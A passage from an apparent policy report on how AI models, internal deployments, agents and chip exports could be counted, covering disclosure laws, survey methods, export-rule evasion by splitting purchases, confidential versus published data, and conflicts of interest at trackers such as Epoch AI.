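| California's SB 53 | Safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, report on each released model, yearly incident summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety protocols, yearly reports by a state office |
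| Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 pledge | Nothing guaranteed | Whatever the companies and evaluators agree to publish |

The EU's law is the most useful for counting models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Epoch AI has tried to identify the models above the same threshold from outside, and lists 33. An official list wouldn't have to include compute figures, though, and the law protects trade secrets.

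Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also agree to send detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, and to publish summaries only where that helps to reduce serious risks. It is less clear how far the Act covers internal models. Its preamble exempts models for purely internal use in some circumstances, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules.

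California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

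These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without identifying the companies. The summary may show that something went wrong at the developer of an unreleased model, but not which models exist or how long staff have used them. None of the laws in the table clearly requires a company to publish the date its staff started using a model.

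Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could find out much more than officials who receive quarterly summaries. Evaluators can ask about a model before it has a name, whereas a summary covers only what the company decided to assess. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

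The pledge is voluntary, and its value to the public depends on who controls publication. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic is the best guide so far. A few basic facts that an evaluator had a guaranteed right to publish, such as how many models are in wide internal use and when each entered that use, would add more to the trackers than a longer report that the company could redact.

Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws, so its effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would depend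 on how strict the final text is.

### Who could count private deployments and agents

Statistical offices are best placed to measure private deployments, because only the organisation itself knows that it runs a model on its own servers. The US Census Bureau could ask businesses that report using AI whether any of it runs on their own computers.

The sample is large enough to give a useful answer. About 5,000 of the 20,000 businesses that reply to each survey use AI. If 5% of these ran their own models, the margin of error from sampling would be about ±0.6 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. Errors from non-response would probably be larger, and an office manager filling in the survey may not know where the model runs. Even so, the survey would provide a published estimate, which does not exist now.

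Cloud providers record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, but these records don't show whether the customer is running a chatbot, training a model or simulating the weather. They are therefore better for counting rented chips than uses of AI. Providers could find out more by inspecting what customers run, but many customers would refuse to allow it.

The companies that run agent platforms have the best records of agents. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents on its main internal platform and Microsoft's figure of 50 million on Agent 365 show that counting is practical, but no authority routinely collects such numbers. Adding up the companies' totals would count some agents more than once. If a bank builds an agent with Microsoft's tools, using an OpenAI model on a third company's servers, then Microsoft, OpenAI and the server company could all report it.

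A rule would avoid this if it required only the company that starts the session to report it. It would still miss agents that people run with open-weight models on their own machines, and identifiers would help only for agents that carry them. Business surveys could cover some of the rest by including a question on whether a firm runs agents without an outside platform.

Military and intelligence use will probably stay uncounted. American civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but intelligence agencies are exempt and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses. Legislators with security clearance can ask for more information, although they usually can't repeat the answers in public.

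### Objections to collecting the data

Companies object that reporting would expose trade secrets. The number and type of chips at a site can reveal how large a model a developer plans to train. Publishing only a national total helps, unless the country has few companies. Suppose two cloud providers operate in a country and the government publishes a total of 300,000 chips. A provider that has 200,000 can work out that its rival has 100,000. Statistical offices withhold such figures or merge them with others, so a small country's number might have to appear only within a regional total. Delaying publication by six months would also make the figure less useful to competitors.

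Security is a better reason for secrecy when the record names individual sites. Thieves or saboteurs could use a list of buildings that includes their chips and customers. The largest sites are already visible from space and listed in Epoch AI's database, so publishing their existence adds little risk, but publishing their exact equipment and users could add more. A confidential government register is also a risk, because anyone who broke into it would get everything at once. In Malaysia, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times wants a secure reporting system before disclosure begins.

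Customer checks raise privacy questions because they create records of who rents computing power and who owns the renter. The American rule limits this by focusing on large amounts of computing and on companies, which leaves out almost every individual user. Signal-delay checks are less intrusive still, because they don't reveal what data a chip is processing or require a switch that could turn the chip off. Many foreign customers may distrust them anyway. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer's article describes an industry fear that tracking would push buyers towards Huawei.

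Some of the costs of location checks are small. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimates that updating the chips' software could cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost about $25,000 each a year. Together, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the price of one to four racks of Blackwell chips. The real cost could be higher, because the estimate is from 2025 and the think tank supports location checks, but it could still be a small share of the chips' value.

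Paperwork may cost more. An executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". The burden will be heavier for small resellers than for Nvidia. BIS could reduce it by accepting the same customer records for several purchases, though it would have to check that a data centre's customers hadn't changed in the meantime.

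The hardest objection to answer is that people can split their activity to stay below a threshold. The American rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, which should catch a single training run across several sites. But ten unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company and stay below the limit. The company could use the 7,000 chips to run many copies of a finished model, because the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

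If BIS suspects diversion, it can order a supplier to get a licence even below the limit, but it has to notice the pattern first. Requiring cloud providers to report every large customer's total, without requiring a licence for each, would make splitting easier to see. It would also mean more reporting on customers who had done nothing wrong, and it still wouldn't link a company's rentals from different providers unless they all recorded its ultimate owner the same way.

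### Confidential reports and published totals

Confidential reporting gets better data, because a company will tell a regulator things it wouldn't tell a competitor. It is also enough for enforcement, since BIS can refuse a licence without publishing the data. But if the numbers stay inside the government, outside researchers can't check them, and officials can quote only the ones that suit them. For example, outsiders still don't know exactly what the Commerce Department counted in its low estimate of Huawei's chip production.

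Governments can collect data from individual businesses and publish only the totals. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a business, but the bureau still publishes survey totals every two weeks. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and other figures. The Commission publishes the totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Data centres don't have to report how many AI chips they have under this scheme, but the reporting system already exists.

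BIS could likewise use its new reports to publish quarterly export totals for each country. A total of 1.6 billion TPP, for example, would equal about 100,000 H100e. Publishing these totals would not reveal customers' names. Epoch AI could compare each total with the sites it had found in that country and calculate its coverage from an official number instead of its own model of world sales. The monthly reports cover only American users in five countries, so BIS would have to add deliveries under licence and count actual deliveries separately from approvals.

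Readers would have to trust the government to add up the published totals honestly, even though it restricts China's access to chips and has an interest in showing that the restrictions work. An independent auditor could check the totals against a random sample of the confidential records. Researchers would still have to estimate smuggling, but they would have more reliable totals to start from.

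### How independent the trackers are

Until governments publish such totals, readers depend on trackers with ties to the AI industry. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI while measuring their models and computing power. It is more open than most consultancies in listing these clients, but their names don't show how much they paid or whether they could review anything before publication.

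One of these contracts has already damaged trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult math problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about the arrangement.

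The episode is more relevant to benchmark scores than to chip counts. OpenAI could benefit from seeing test questions in advance, but it has no comparable way to influence an estimate based on Nvidia's revenue or a photograph of cooling towers. Epoch AI also publishes its methods and has publicly corrected large errors, including its overestimate of Amazon's chips. A more plausible risk is that a tracker avoids subjects that would annoy a client, which is difficult for readers to detect because they see only the research that was published.

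Donors create a different kind of dependence. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest funder, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave large grants to CSET and to CNAS, which produced one of the estimates of chip smuggling. Groups with the same funder may hire people with similar views and pay attention to similar risks, so agreement between them deserves a little less weight than agreement between unconnected groups. These ties aren't evidence that any of their figures are wrong.

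The AI Index has ties to companies through its data as well as its steering committee. Microsoft, which sells AI, owns LinkedIn and GitHub, two of the seven suppliers in the index's 2026 report. McKinsey, which supplies the figures on business adoption, advises companies on how to adopt AI. The OECD relies far less on companies, but its funding comes from the governments whose policies it records.

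A tracker that refused all contact with AI companies would avoid these conflicts but lose a lot of information. METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access. Even though METR takes no payment from AI companies, a company that dislikes its findings can refuse access next time. Embedded evaluators will face the same problem unless a law or a binding contract protects their access.

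Public money would help with some of this work, although governments have policies to defend and the EU's AI Office is also a client of Epoch AI. A simpler improvement is for trackers to publish the value of each contract with a company they measure, and any right the company has to see or change the results. Readers could then treat figures about paying clients with more caution.
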